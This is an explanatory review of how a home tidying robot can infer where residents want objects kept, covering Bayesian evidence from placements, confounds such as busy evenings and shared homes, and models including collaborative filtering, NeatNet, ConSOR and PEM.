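Cereal on the worktop is evidence that it belongs there only if a resident, not the robot, put it there after finishing with it. That person must also have had time to put it elsewhere and another place to put it, and nobody else's wishes can have limited the choice. A list of objects and surfaces records none of this, so the robot has to estimate it from other evidence.

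### How much one placement is worth

The robot has to compare how likely the placement would be if the person preferred that spot with how likely it would be anyway. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of these two probabilities by the odds the robot started with:

$$\frac{P(\text{prefers}\mid\text{seen there})}{P(\text{indifferent}\mid\text{seen there})}=\frac{P(\text{seen there}\mid\text{prefers})}{P(\text{seen there}\mid\text{indifferent})}\times\frac{P(\text{prefers})}{P(\text{indifferent})}$$

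Suppose a robot finds a mug hanging on a hook at the far end of the kitchen. In this invented example, an owner who prefers the hook would leave the mug there with probability 0.8, and an indifferent owner with probability 0.1, because few people cross a room for no reason. If the robot began with even odds that the owner prefers the hook, the odds are now 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent.

Suppose the mug stands on the nearest worktop instead. An owner who prefers the worktop would leave it there with probability 0.8, and an indifferent owner with probability 0.6. The odds that the owner prefers the worktop are then only 4 to 3, or 57 per cent. The robot would need to see eight separate placements on the worktop to be as confident as one placement on the hook would make it. A mug that has stood untouched for eight days counts as only one placement, because it reflects a single decision.

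Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review how people infer things about others from objects, and describe a similar effect in judgements of copying. When two people produce the same design, adults and children suspect copying more strongly if the design is inefficient. Two people can easily arrive at an efficient design independently, just as almost anyone might leave a mug on the nearest worktop.

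But effort depends on the person and the route. Someone who passes the far hook on the way to the door can use it with no extra effort, so the robot needs data on how people move around the kitchen before it can count distance as effort.

### How people reconstruct what happened

People seem to draw conclusions from objects easily. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, describe an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone on it. A visitor can guess that the receptionist was restless and not very busy. The visitor can also guess that the receptionist will be back soon, since people seldom abandon their phones.

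They propose that people make such guesses by reconstructing the events behind the scene. In their experiments, the scene $s$ is a small simulated room with a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. An observer has to work out which door $d$ someone came in by and which corner $g$ they were heading for. The model considers every path $t$ the person could have taken:

$$P(d,g\mid s)\propto P(d,g)\sum_t P(s\mid t)\,P(t\mid d,g)$$

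The last term is high for efficient paths from that door to that corner. $P(s\mid t)$ is the chance that a person on that path would leave those crumbs. The chance is one in ten if the path has ten steps and crosses the pile, and zero if the path misses the pile. This is close to RLSP's sum over possible pasts, but it separates what people do from the traces they leave.

Forty people judged 23 of these rooms, and their average answers correlated with the model's at 0.94. A simpler statistical model, trained on the distances between crumbs, doors and corners, reached 0.49. Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken, and the doors and corners in their drawings closely matched the first group's answers.

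In a third experiment, the rooms had two piles of crumbs and participants judged whether one person or two had been there. The correlation between their judgments and the model's fell to 0.76, with a wide margin of error. Participants struggled most when one visitor was somewhat more likely than two, or the reverse. A robot in a family kitchen faces that problem with every object. The first experiment was also easier than a real kitchen because the researchers told participants that everyone walked directly to a single goal.

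The separate term for traces matters for a tidying robot because many actions leave none. A mug that someone washes and rehangs every morning looks the same as one that nobody has touched since spring. A robot that sees the two mugs only once cannot tell them apart, even though someone has put the first on its hook hundreds of times.

### Too busy, still in use, or left as a reminder

Lack of time is probably the most common reason for a misleading arrangement. Smarr, Long and colleagues interviewed ten younger and ten older adults for *Understanding younger and older adults' needs for home organization support*. They describe home organisation as a common problem at all ages that can waste people's time and strain their relationships. *Exploring the role of robots in home organization* (Pantofaru, Takayama and colleagues, 2012) also bases its design advice on interviews about how organisation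 works and fails in real homes.

A robot can allow for this if it can tell that the household was busy. Suppose a mug's owner prefers to keep it either on a hook or on the worktop, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. An owner who prefers the hook leaves the mug on the worktop with probability 0.2 on a quiet evening and 0.7 on a hectic one. An owner who prefers the worktop leaves it there with probability 0.8 on either kind of evening. Finding the mug on the worktop then makes a preference for the worktop 80 per cent likely after a quiet evening, but only 53 per cent likely after a hectic one. Unwashed pans and unpacked shopping would suggest a hectic evening. Seeing the owner return the mug to its hook at the weekend would be better evidence of the owner's preference.

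An object may also be out because someone is using it. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) compared their model of household routines with FreMEn, an older method that predicts where things will be from the time of day. If someone has breakfast early, a robot using FreMEn may put the bowl back in the cabinet while they are still eating from it. Patel and Chernova's model also uses the current locations of objects, which helps, but they acknowledge that it might clear the table too soon if someone eats unusually slowly. Milk and cereal next to the bowl suggest that breakfast is still going on, as does a person at the table. The model also does not distinguish clean bowls from dirty ones, although whether a bowl is clean often determines whether it belongs in the cabinet or the sink.

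People leave some objects out on purpose, but only temporarily. *The Upcycled Home*, a field study of ten Pittsburgh families by Williams, Pulivarthy and colleagues, describes a retired woman who keeps a folder on the table because she still has to phone a company about a missing car manual. If a robot filed the folder with the others, she would lose her reminder.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give other examples of objects as messages, such as a small item left on a seat to show that it is taken. *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals* (Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) reports that people in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging group in the Bolivian Amazon, could work out what an object's placement meant without relying on a local convention. An object that stands alone in a prominent place, away from others of its kind, may be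 a message. If it is gone once the message has been acted on, it was not being stored there.

### Convenience and habit

Convenience is harder to judge because it can be a reason for storing something somewhere or a reason for dropping it there. Someone might keep a mug by the kettle because it is easy to reach when making tea, but leave one on the arm of the sofa because that was the easiest place to put it down. To tell the two apart, the robot can watch the next time someone uses the mug. If they fill it where it stands, it was probably stored there, but if they carry it to the kitchen first, it probably was not.

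Fashae and colleagues found that convenience is part of what people want. They asked 63 people to arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, once from scratch and once by changing an existing layout. After each task, participants rated how satisfied they were and how much they agreed with 12 statements, three for each of the study's four considerations. One statement about habit was "I placed each item based on my everyday routine."

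The researchers used factor analysis to group answers that rose and fell together. The four resulting groups broadly matched the four considerations and accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in answers. The researchers then tested whether each consideration predicted satisfaction. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of higher satisfaction were three times as high when a person's rating for that consideration was one standard deviation higher.

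| Consideration | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Spatial practicality (fit with the space) | 3.01 (1.67–5.44) |
| Habitual convenience (easy reach) | 1.90 (1.17–3.09) |
| Semantic coherence (related things together) | 3.10 (1.49–6.45) |
| Commonsense appropriateness (expected places) | 1.62 (0.91–2.90) |

The result for common sense was not statistically significant. Participants also rated spatial practicality and habitual convenience more important than the other two. A robot that dismissed every convenient placement as laziness would therefore ignore one of the main things people care about.

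The considerations overlap in practice. One of the three statements about habit was closely tied to the spatial group, and Fashae and colleagues point out that a mug by the kettle is both routine and a sensible use of the space. A robot that sees the mug there cannot tell which reason mattered unless the owner moves the kettle. If the owner then moves the mug too, it was there for convenience, but if the mug stays, it may be there out of habit or because the owner likes that spot for some other reason.

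An unusual place is also poor evidence of mess, because people differ so much in where they put things. Fashae and colleagues compared participants' layouts using an index that is 1 for identical arrangements and 0 for arrangements with nothing in common. The average was 0.27 overall, 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. For a room with ten objects, 0.27 means two people put about four of them in the same place.

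The participants arranged pictures of rooms they did not live in, without having to cook there or consider anyone else. The results show what people aim for when they have time to think, but not how far their own kitchens fall short of it. In *Robots in the Home*, Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015) instead studied how people organise real kitchens. They released the data and used it in a first attempt at having a robot return objects to their places.

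### No better place, or somebody else's doing

Sometimes people put an object in a poor place because there is no good one. One participant in Fashae and colleagues' study put many of the living-room items on the coffee table because they would not have kept those items in a living room at all. Others mentioned missing hooks and power outlets. A robot that learned from that arrangement would treat the coffee table as a popular place for storage.

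An object may not be where people want it if it sits among unrelated things or next to a full shelf of similar ones. If there are eleven identical glasses in a cupboard and a twelfth on the fridge, the cupboard is probably full. The best evidence comes when space opens up. If a glass breaks and someone moves the twelfth into the cupboard, it was on the fridge only for lack of room.

The person who moved an object may also not be the person whose preferences matter. One mother in the Pittsburgh study told Williams and colleagues that her sons had buried her wedding silver in the garden as pirate treasure. Burying it took effort, so on the effort argument alone, a robot that found the silver would have strong evidence that it belonged there. Effort shows that someone meant to put an object somewhere, but not that the household wants it to stay there.

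To recognize when a visitor or child has put something away, the robot can check whether the object has been put there only once, whether that happened during a visit, and whether similar objects are kept elsewhere. The owner's response is more informative. If a friend washes up and puts the colander in the wrong cupboard, the owner will usually move it back when they find it, and a robot that sees this learns both that the friend's choice was wrong and where the colander goes.

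### Following objects over weeks

Most of these checks require the robot to keep track of objects over time. Robots already do this to find things. In many tracking models, the probability that an object is still in place falls with the time since the robot last saw it, according to the summary in *PreSIST* (2026).

*Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) presents HiPer, a model that learns how mobile each individual object is. It starts with an estimate based on objects of similar appearance and size, then updates it with each observation. In one of the paper's examples, two mugs both start with an expected stay of two days, which gives each about a 61 per cent chance of staying for one more day. One mug never moves, and the other moves every second day. Under HiPer's update rule, if detection were perfect, the estimated chance of staying another day would, after 30 days, be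 about 80 per cent for the first mug and 55 per cent for the second. In 116 of 120 simulated test sequences, HiPer was better than a standard persistence filter at predicting which objects would stay.

But an object can stay in one place without belonging there. A mug that has not moved for a month may be in its proper place, or it may have rolled behind the toaster. A mug that goes to the sink every day and back to its hook every night would count as highly mobile, even though its owner chooses the hook again each night. For a tidying robot, repeated returns to a place are much better evidence that an object belongs there than a long stay, because each return is a new decision.

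Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes*, model such cycles directly. For every surface where an object has appeared, their system estimates how soon it will leave and how soon it will come back. The system combines these estimates with a daily rhythm learned from past observations or supplied by a language model, and relies more on that rhythm the longer it goes without a new observation. The researchers tested it in simulation and on three weeks of laboratory observations, where it predicted future locations better than the methods they compared it with.

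A system that tracks objects can learn that a mug goes from cupboard to worktop to sink and back, but not which of the three is the mug's home. The time it spends in each place isn't always a reliable guide, because in a household that washes up in the morning, mugs spend every night in the sink. The place where someone puts a mug after washing it is a better guess, but the robot has to recognise washing to use that clue.

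*FlowMaps* (2026) presents a model that predicts where people will leave things and argues that the model need not identify the activity that moved them. That is reasonable for a robot looking for the keys, but a robot that tidies needs to know whether the keys are on the sofa because someone keeps them there or because they fell out of a pocket.

Patel and Chernova trained their model on HOMER, a dataset they built of five simulated households, each with 108 objects and 50 days of training data. They based the routines on the daily schedules of 21 crowd workers and 23 other participants' descriptions of how they do each activity. They scored the model on 10 further days by comparing its predictions with the moves the simulated person made over the next half hour.

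| Method | Used objects: right place | Used objects: wrong place | Used objects: not moved | Unused objects moved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average object locations | 23.0% | 16.2% | 60.8% | 8.9% |
| FreMEn | 29.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Patel and Chernova's model | 40.5% | 3.8% | 55.7% | 0.8% |

The model's main improvement was that it made fewer wrong moves. When a routine was irregular, as breakfast was in one household, it left objects where they were. It outperformed both alternatives with as little as five days of data. Real homes would probably be harder, since the test routines were built from typical schedules and are likely to contain fewer interruptions and half-finished jobs than real ones.

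### Shared homes

In a home with several residents, an object can be somewhere none of them would have chosen. If one tenant wants the blender on the top shelf and another on the bottom, it may end up on the middle one. A robot that assumed the home had only one resident would wrongly infer a preference for the middle shelf.

Such negotiations are common. Conflicts over objects came up in seven of Williams and colleagues' home tours. Rooms tend to have owners who set the rules. One 12-year-old girl was delighted to include her grandmother's bedroom in the tour because she was not normally free to use it. Shared rooms such as living rooms have no clear owner, so the household has to negotiate their rules. A robot could therefore estimate each person's preferences from rooms that belong only to them, then use those estimates to interpret the living room.

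Residents also differ in how much of the arranging they do. In some of the families, one person kept track of the state of the home and told others what needed doing. In another, one partner spent about four hours a day in the kitchen. Such a kitchen probably reflects the preferences of the partner who works in it much more than the other partner's.

A small calculation shows why the arrangement alone cannot separate what people want from how much say they have. Ana wants the mugs on the worktop and Ben wants them in the cabinet. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of their preferences and $\alpha$ Ana's share of the say. The household's overall pull towards the worktop is

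$$\alpha a-(1-\alpha)b$$

If Ana and Ben have equal say and Ana cares twice as much, with $a=2$ and $b=1$, the pull is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if Ana has 80 per cent of the say and Ben cares more, with $a=1$ and $b=1.5$. Under the exponential rule, the mugs are on the worktop about 62 per cent of the time in both homes. Someone living alone with a mild preference for the worktop would produce the same figure.

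The robot would need to see the household under different conditions. If Ana goes away for a week and the mugs move to the cabinet, the robot learns something about Ben. Complaints are also evidence. *Who went fishing?*, which opens with the example of a shared kitchen, reports an experiment in which participants inferred what each member of a group had done from how much blame each received.

Even a robot that worked all this out would have to decide whose preferences to follow. If it keeps the current arrangement, it preserves a compromise that the residents have at least learned to live with, but it also enforces the preferences of whoever has been getting their way. Ben may have tolerated the mugs on the worktop partly because he could move one into the cabinet when he felt like it. He loses that option if the robot returns the mug to the worktop within the hour.

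### After the robot has tidied

Once the robot starts work, it creates part of the arrangement itself. Suppose the owner leaves a mug on the worktop once, which makes a preference for the worktop 57 per cent likely on the earlier numbers. The robot then puts the mug back there on each of the next seven evenings. If it counted those placements as the owner's, its confidence would rise to 91 per cent, even though they gave it no new evidence of what the owner prefers.

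A robot that logs its own placements can avoid this error by giving them no weight as evidence. Its confidence then stays at 57 per cent until a person moves the mug. The log also lets the robot recognise corrections. If the log shows that the robot put the mug on the worktop, and the robot later finds it on the hook, somebody has taken the trouble to move it.

The owner's preference is less clear when nobody moves the mug. Suppose an owner who prefers the hook would move the mug there on only one day in ten, and an owner who prefers the worktop would do so on one day in a hundred. One such move favours the hook by 10 to 1. A day without one favours the worktop by only 1.1 to 1, and a whole week by less than 2 to 1. The evidence for the worktop is even weaker if the owner has given up correcting the robot.

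A log also doesn't show what the household would have done without the robot. Patel and Chernova were able to score their model against the moves the user would have made without assistance because their households were simulated. In a real home, a robot that clears the table at nine never finds out where the family would have put things at ten, so it gets less new evidence as it gets better at tidying.

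Their demonstration with a physical robot shows how the robot's own actions can make the record misleading. The robot takes out the cereal, milk and bowl before breakfast and puts them away if the user skips the meal. The objects have then moved much as they would on an ordinary morning, although nobody ate. If the robot later learned from those movements without checking its log, it would become more certain of a breakfast routine that the user might be giving up.

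The robot also influences where people put things. If it puts the tahini beside the honey, the owner may put the next jar there too, just because jars are now kept there. The log correctly lists the second jar as the owner's placement, but the owner was partly following the robot. The log can also be wrong. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues note that robots can confuse identical objects, such as three white mugs, and a robot that cannot tell the mugs apart cannot reliably record which one it moved.

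The robot should keep a record of how the home was arranged before its first day, because that arrangement is free of all these effects. The record will become outdated as the household changes, so the robot could also leave some objects for people to put away themselves. They would have a little more tidying to do, but the robot would see where they now choose to put things.

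## Predicting where an object goes from past arrangements

Once a robot has excluded its own placements and the obvious mess, it can treat what remains as examples of how the household wants things arranged. Several trained models learn from such examples which objects people keep together, or where people keep them, and predict a place for the next object on the assumption that the same patterns will hold. Unlike RLSP, they do not model how the room came to be arranged that way. The main practical difference between them is the source of the examples, which may be other people's homes, the same home on earlier days, or only the current state of the shelves.

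### Collaborative filtering

Online shops recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes, a technique called collaborative filtering. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applies it to tidying. Because every home has different shelves, the model learns whether a given person would keep two objects together rather than where each object goes. A rating of 1 means the same container and 0 means separate ones, so the robot can get many of its owner's ratings by looking at how the shelves are already arranged.

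The ratings form a large table with a row for each pair of objects and a column for each person. Most of its cells are empty. The model predicts the missing rating of person $j$ for pair $i$ as

$$\hat r_{ij}=\mu+b_i+b_j+\mathbf{s}_i^{\top}\mathbf{t}_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all known ratings. The bias $b_i$ is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and $b_j$ is high for people who tend to group things more than others do. The last term captures personal taste by multiplying two short lists of numbers, called factors, one describing the pair and the other the person. Training sets all the biases and factors together to minimize error on the known ratings, with a small penalty on large values.

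In the tahini kitchen, the peanut butter is with the bread and the pickles are in the fridge door. Suppose the robot also has ratings from two other people, Lena and Marc. Lena groups foods that she eats together, and Marc keeps all his jars in one place. One factor is enough to describe this difference.

| Pair | Lena | Marc | Owner | Pair's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter and bread | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
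| Peanut butter and pickles | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tahini and bread | 1 | 0 | ? | 1 |
| Tahini and pickles | 0 | 1 | ? | −1 |
| Person's factor | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | |

The ten known ratings average 0.5, and all the biases can be zero. The owner's two known ratings match Lena's, so the owner gets the same factor as Lena. The prediction is then 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 for tahini and bread, and 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0 for tahini and pickles, so the tahini goes with the bread. The penalty would pull both predictions slightly towards 0.5. A robot that averaged Lena's and Marc's ratings would get 0.5 for both pairs and have no basis for choosing between the bread and the pickles.

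Abdo and colleagues trained their model on answers from 1,284 people, who each rated whether they would store about 30 pairs of groceries together, using "no", "maybe" or "yes". They gave the model three factors without specifying what each should mean, but some of the patterns it found are easy to recognise. For example, the pairs closest to pasta and tomato sauce included pancakes and maple syrup, which suggests that many people store things according to what they use together. Given 12 of a new person's ratings, the model predicted 65 per cent of that person's other ratings exactly, compared with 50 per cent for a baseline that used everyone's average.

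Ratings for pairs of objects can conflict when the robot sorts all the objects into groups. For example, someone may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. Abdo and colleagues therefore build a graph that links each pair of objects, with stronger links for higher ratings, then divide the objects into groups so that the links between groups are as weak as possible. Finding the best division takes too long when there are many objects, so they approximate it with spectral clustering. This method gives each object coordinates that place strongly linked objects close together, then divides the objects into clusters. Their method also estimates how many groups the person wants and merges some if there are too few shelves.

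Even complete ratings did not always produce the right arrangement. When 16 people rated every pair among 11 objects, only five left the resulting shelves unchanged, and participants moved two objects on average.

### Objects that nobody has rated

If no one in the database has rated tahini, the robot has no factors for it, but it can look tahini up in the category trees of online shops. Robohub's *Watch this service robot predict your organizing preferences* (2016) gives the example of cake mix, which shops list with flour under "baking".

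The similarity $\rho$ between two products is the depth of the most specific category they share, divided by the average depth of the products themselves. Two products at depth 5 that share a category at depth 4 have a similarity of 0.8. To predict whether the new object $o_*$ belongs with a known object $o_k$, the model starts from their similarity and corrects it using the owner's ratings of comparable objects:

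$$\hat r(o_*,o_k)=\rho_{*k}+\frac{\sum_l \rho_{*l}\,\big(r(o_l,o_k)-\rho_{lk}\big)}{\sum_l \rho_{*l}}$$

Suppose tahini has a similarity of 0.8 to peanut butter and 0.6 to olive oil, and the category tree gives all three a similarity of 0.4 to bread. The owner keeps peanut butter with the bread, a rating of 1, which is 0.6 above the tree's prediction. The owner keeps olive oil away from the bread, a rating of 0, which is 0.4 below it. The average of these two corrections, weighted by each item's similarity to tahini, is (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4)/1.4, or about 0.17. Adding this raises the prediction for tahini and bread from 0.4 to 0.57. The full method combines category trees from several shops and gives more weight to those that best predict the owner's known ratings.

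This worked for most objects. With toys, the model chose the right box for a new item 83 per cent of the time. But it could not make a prediction for a flashlight, because the trees listed nothing similar among the other toys. It failed on bread and candy in the grocery test for the same reason.

### How well the pairs predict shelves

In their main shelf test, Abdo and colleagues asked 15 people to arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves. They then removed some of the objects and had the model put them back. The model misplaced 19 per cent of the removed objects when one was missing and 41 per cent when ten were. Placing objects by their average ratings misplaced 36 and 54 per cent. But with twelve objects missing, the average ratings did better, because the five objects left gave too little evidence of personal taste.

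The researchers also asked 15 other people to finish arranging strangers' shelves. These people misplaced 7 per cent of objects when they had two to place and about a third when they had ten. This suggests that much of the model's error came from how little a half-empty shelf shows about where things belong. In 25 trials, a physical robot had to put away two objects on shelves that already held 15, and the model predicted the right shelf 82 per cent of the time.

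These results are more than a decade old, and the robot identified objects by markers stuck to them, but the method is still useful and later robots have used variants of it. In *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*, Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023) factorise a table whose entries are whole placements, such as a mug on the kitchen counter, so the method predicts a surface directly, without clustering. Their robot took a mug to the kitchen for one user and to the living room for another. But both users came from an existing dataset, so the trials did not show whether a robot could work out a new owner's tastes from the home itself.

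### NeatNet and the preference vector

Pair ratings can show that a fork goes with a plate, but not which side of the plate it goes on. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) presents NeatNet, a model that predicts positions. NeatNet is a variational autoencoder, like the network that learns Deep RLSP's features. It compresses a person's arrangement into a preference vector, a short list of numbers describing how that person arranges things.

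NeatNet's input is a graph in which every object is linked to every other. Each object has a position and an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar objects. NeatNet gets these embeddings from a model trained on web text, where words such as "salt" and "pepper" appear in similar sentences. It can therefore handle an object it has never seen, as long as it has the object's name.

The network updates each object's numbers using those of the others, learning as it does so which relationships matter. It then adds the objects together and estimates the preference vector $u$. If the person has arranged several scenes, it averages the estimates. A second network, the decoder, receives $u$ and the list of objects without their positions, and predicts where each one goes. Training minimises

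$$\lVert \hat x-x\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. The second term penalises differences between $q(u)$, the estimated distribution of $u$, and a standard bell curve, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps different people's vectors close enough together for the decoder to generalise between them.

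Because $u$ is short, it has to store facts that affect many objects at once. When the researchers trained NeatNet on dining table arrangements with $u$ limited to two numbers, the values of $u$ for left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters. NeatNet had no information about handedness except where people had put things.

The data came from 75 people who arranged simple scenes in a web-based simulator. The researchers trained NeatNet on arrangements from 67 of them and tested it on those from the other eight. In one test, it had to predict the position of an object missing from a dining table. The table below gives the average error in centimetres.

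| Method | Cup | Fork | Knife | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position among the training users | 11.4 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| NeatNet | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Personalisation helped most with the cutlery, since the average of a left-handed and a right-handed layout suits neither person. It did not help with the plate, which nearly everyone puts in the same spot.

On a scale from 0 to 10, users also gave NeatNet's reconstructions of their own scenes an average of 8.8 and their original arrangements 8.5, apparently because the model had straightened objects that they had placed carelessly. In another test, NeatNet had to place a laptop on a desk, although its training data included no laptops. A simpler method put the laptop beside the object with the most similar name, the desktop computer, which was under the desk. Users rated this placement 1.7 and NeatNet's 9.2.

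Eight people is a small test group, and a dining table follows much stronger conventions than a kitchen cupboard. NeatNet also needs other people's arrangements of the same scene. When Ramachandruni and Chernova trained it on the shelves and cabinets in PARSEC, it performed poorly. They attribute this to too little data for each room.

A preference vector is also hard to inspect, so someone who finds the mugs in an odd place cannot tell which of its numbers to change. Fashae and colleagues propose their four considerations as a more readable alternative, and report that arrangements generated with participants' own weights for these considerations fit human preferences.

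### ConSOR and the current arrangement

A robot may have no record of the owner's earlier arrangements. *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) presents a model that was trained on thousands of complete arrangements but, in a new room, uses only what is already on the shelves.

ConSOR describes each object with an embedding (a list of numbers) from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and adds a code for the container the object is in. Objects waiting to be put away have the code for the table. A Transformer, a neural network that can relate each object to all the others, then computes a new embedding for every object. Training makes the new embeddings of two objects more similar if the objects share a container in the finished arrangement and less similar if they do not. To place an object, ConSOR averages the new embeddings of the objects in each container and chooses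 the container whose average is most similar to the object's own embedding.

The same object can therefore get different numbers in different rooms. In one example, the only clue to the owner's scheme is a spoon that is placed apart from the other kitchen items. Its position shows that the owner sorts things by shape and handling, so the robot should not group them by room.

The researchers generated their training and test scenes from four rules. Three grouped objects by type, by shop category or by how people handle them. The fourth put one of everything in each container, as when someone packs several identical lunches. Depending on the rule, ConSOR completed 98 to 100 per cent of test scenes without a mistake, and 91 to 100 per cent with kinds of objects it had not seen in training.

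Even when told which rule applied, collaborative filtering completed about 90 per cent of scenes under the first three rules and none under the fourth. Pair ratings cannot express the fourth rule, under which a spoon belongs with one of the plates and apart from the others. GPT-3 completed between 4 and 41 per cent, but it dates from 2020, so this is weak evidence about today's language models.

Real households are much less consistent than these rules. On the arrangements that people made for PARSEC, ConSOR put fewer than four in ten objects on the right surface. In the original tests too, it sometimes made its typical mistake of putting two objects of the same kind in different containers when the owner's rule kept them together. The researchers suspect that the model could not determine which rule applied and mixed two.

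ConSOR also assumes that the robot knows which objects are already in their proper places. That is easy with a bag of new groceries on the table, but not in a living room where half the objects may be out of place. More recent work still relies on the shelf's current arrangement but replaces the trained network. *OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of the objects on a shelf and uses a language model to infer how they are organized.

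### A map of one tidied home

A robot can also learn where things belong without using other people's arrangements, if someone lets it look around the home when everything is in place. *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (Taniguchi, Isobe and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that learns this way.

The robot records what each object is and where it stands in three dimensions. For a few of the objects, a person also names the place. The planner groups these records into regions and estimates how many regions there are. Each region has a centre and a spread, together with probabilities for the kinds of object and the place names that occur there. To put away an object $o$, the planner chooses the region

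$$C^*=\arg\max_{C}\;p(o\mid C)\,p(C)$$

and carries the object to its centre. Suppose 20 per cent of all records come from a toy shelf and 40 per cent of the objects there are cars, while a low table accounts for 30 per cent of records and 10 per cent of its objects are cars. The shelf scores 0.08 and the table 0.03, so a toy car goes on the shelf.

The planner also chooses which object to tidy first. For each object, it divides the probability of finding the object in its new position by the probability of finding it where it is now, then starts with the object with the largest ratio. It will usually move a toy car in the middle of the floor before one beside its shelf. If even the best region for an object scores below a threshold, the robot asks where the object goes. In the tests, it tended to leave such objects until last.

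Taniguchi and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, using tasks from a 2018 robotics competition. When they scored only its decisions, it earned every available point, including those for toys it had to ask about. When the simulated robot also had to pick up the toys and put them down, it earned 70 per cent of the points in a children's room and 56 per cent in a furnished home.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because putting familiar objects back in a familiar room mostly requires remembering where they were. A simple method that returned each object to a recorded position got 97 per cent right in the children's room and 94 per cent in the furnished home. The planner's clearest advantage came from asking about the toys whose places it did not know.

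In these tests, each kind of object had only one correct place. If the owner keeps mugs both in a cupboard and beside the coffee machine, the planner will send every stray mug to the place with the higher score, usually the one where it has seen more mugs. It also treats the home it learned from as tidy, so if a coat was left on a chair that week, the planner will send it back to the chair.

### The Personalized Embedding Model

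A robot serving someone with flexible preferences needs to know both past arrangements and the current one. Collin and Ayub combine the two in their Personalized Embedding Model (PEM), published in June 2026. They train a separate, very small model for each person and room, using only that person's data. Each model runs on an ordinary computer processor.

PEM learns a list of 32 numbers for each object and each surface. It scores the placement of object $x$ on surface $s$ as

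$$\text{score}(x,s)=E_o(x)^{\top}v_s+b_s,\qquad v_s=E_s(s)+c_s+\alpha_s\,g$$

The object's embedding is $E_o(x)$. The surface's embedding, $E_s(s)$, reflects what past arrangements show about that surface, and $b_s$ is a general tendency to use the surface. For the room as it is now, $c_s$ is the average embedding of the objects on the surface, and $g$ is an average over all the surfaces, including the empty ones. The weight $\alpha_s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the room as a whole matters for this surface. PEM converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule that RLSP uses for Alice's choices.

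A simplified example with two shelves shows how past and present arrangements combine. The owner has kept peanut butter on both shelves equally often, so each shelf's embedding contributes 0.5 to its score. Today the bread is on the bottom shelf, which adds 1 to that shelf's score, and the top shelf is empty. Without the biases and the room summary, the bottom shelf scores 1.5 and the top shelf 0.5, which gives the bottom shelf a probability of 73 per cent. If the bread were on the top shelf instead, the probabilities would be reversed.

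Because $c_s$ is an average, unrelated objects on a shelf weaken the signal from related ones. If three unrelated objects that add nothing stand beside the bread, the bread's contribution falls from 1 to 0.25, and the bottom shelf's probability drops to 56 per cent.

To train the model, Collin and Ayub take a past arrangement, remove between one and six objects at random, and have PEM predict where each one was. They make up to eight of these partly filled scenes from each arrangement, so five observations of a kitchen give up to 40. PEM therefore trains on the kind of scene it will face, a room with some objects in place and others still to be placed. It also scores "unplaced" as one of the surfaces, so it learns when not to place an object.

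On PARSEC, PEM put 59 per cent of objects on the same surface as the user had, which equals the result of the best earlier method, one that relies on a large language model. PEM did much worse on APOR, a set of imaginary households generated by a language model, with whole rooms of furniture and 581 kinds of object. It found the right surface for only 17 per cent of the APOR objects that had one, although it correctly left out 56 per cent of those that the simulated user would not have placed. Collin and Ayub's complete system passes PEM's uncertain cases to a language model.

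One likely reason for the weak placements is that PEM learns its embeddings entirely from one household's past arrangements. Five arrangements of at most 20 objects each can cover no more than 100 of the 581 kinds of object, and an object that appears in none of them, such as the newly bought tahini, has an embedding with no useful information.

Collin and Ayub also tested PEM with some of the room's objects on the wrong surfaces. Overall accuracy fell from 29.6 to 29.3 per cent when one of five objects was misplaced, and from 37.0 to 36.9 per cent when two of ten were. They interpret this as robustness to mess, but accuracy would be just as stable if PEM made little use of the current arrangement, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

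### Choosing a model and recognising its failures

The choice depends first on what the robot has to learn from.

| Model | Observations of this home | Data from elsewhere | Sign of its typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | One partly filled set of shelves | Ratings from hundreds of people | Sensible groups on the wrong shelves |
| NeatNet | One or more arrangements by the owner | The same scenes arranged by many people | Poor positions in a room that few others have arranged |
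| ConSOR | A well-filled current arrangement | Thousands of finished arrangements | Objects of one kind split between containers |
| Taniguchi and colleagues' planner | Repeated views of the tidied home | None on where objects go | Every object of a kind sent to a single place |
| PEM | Several past arrangements of the same room | None | Poor guesses for objects with little or no history |

On its first day in a stocked kitchen, a robot has no record of past arrangements, so collaborative filtering and ConSOR are the natural candidates. ConSOR is the weaker choice if the shelves are nearly empty, because it has few objects to compare with the new one. After several weeks, PEM becomes practical for things the household uses regularly. The planner suits a narrower job, such as returning a fixed set of toys to their boxes. NeatNet suits tables and desks, where exact position matters.

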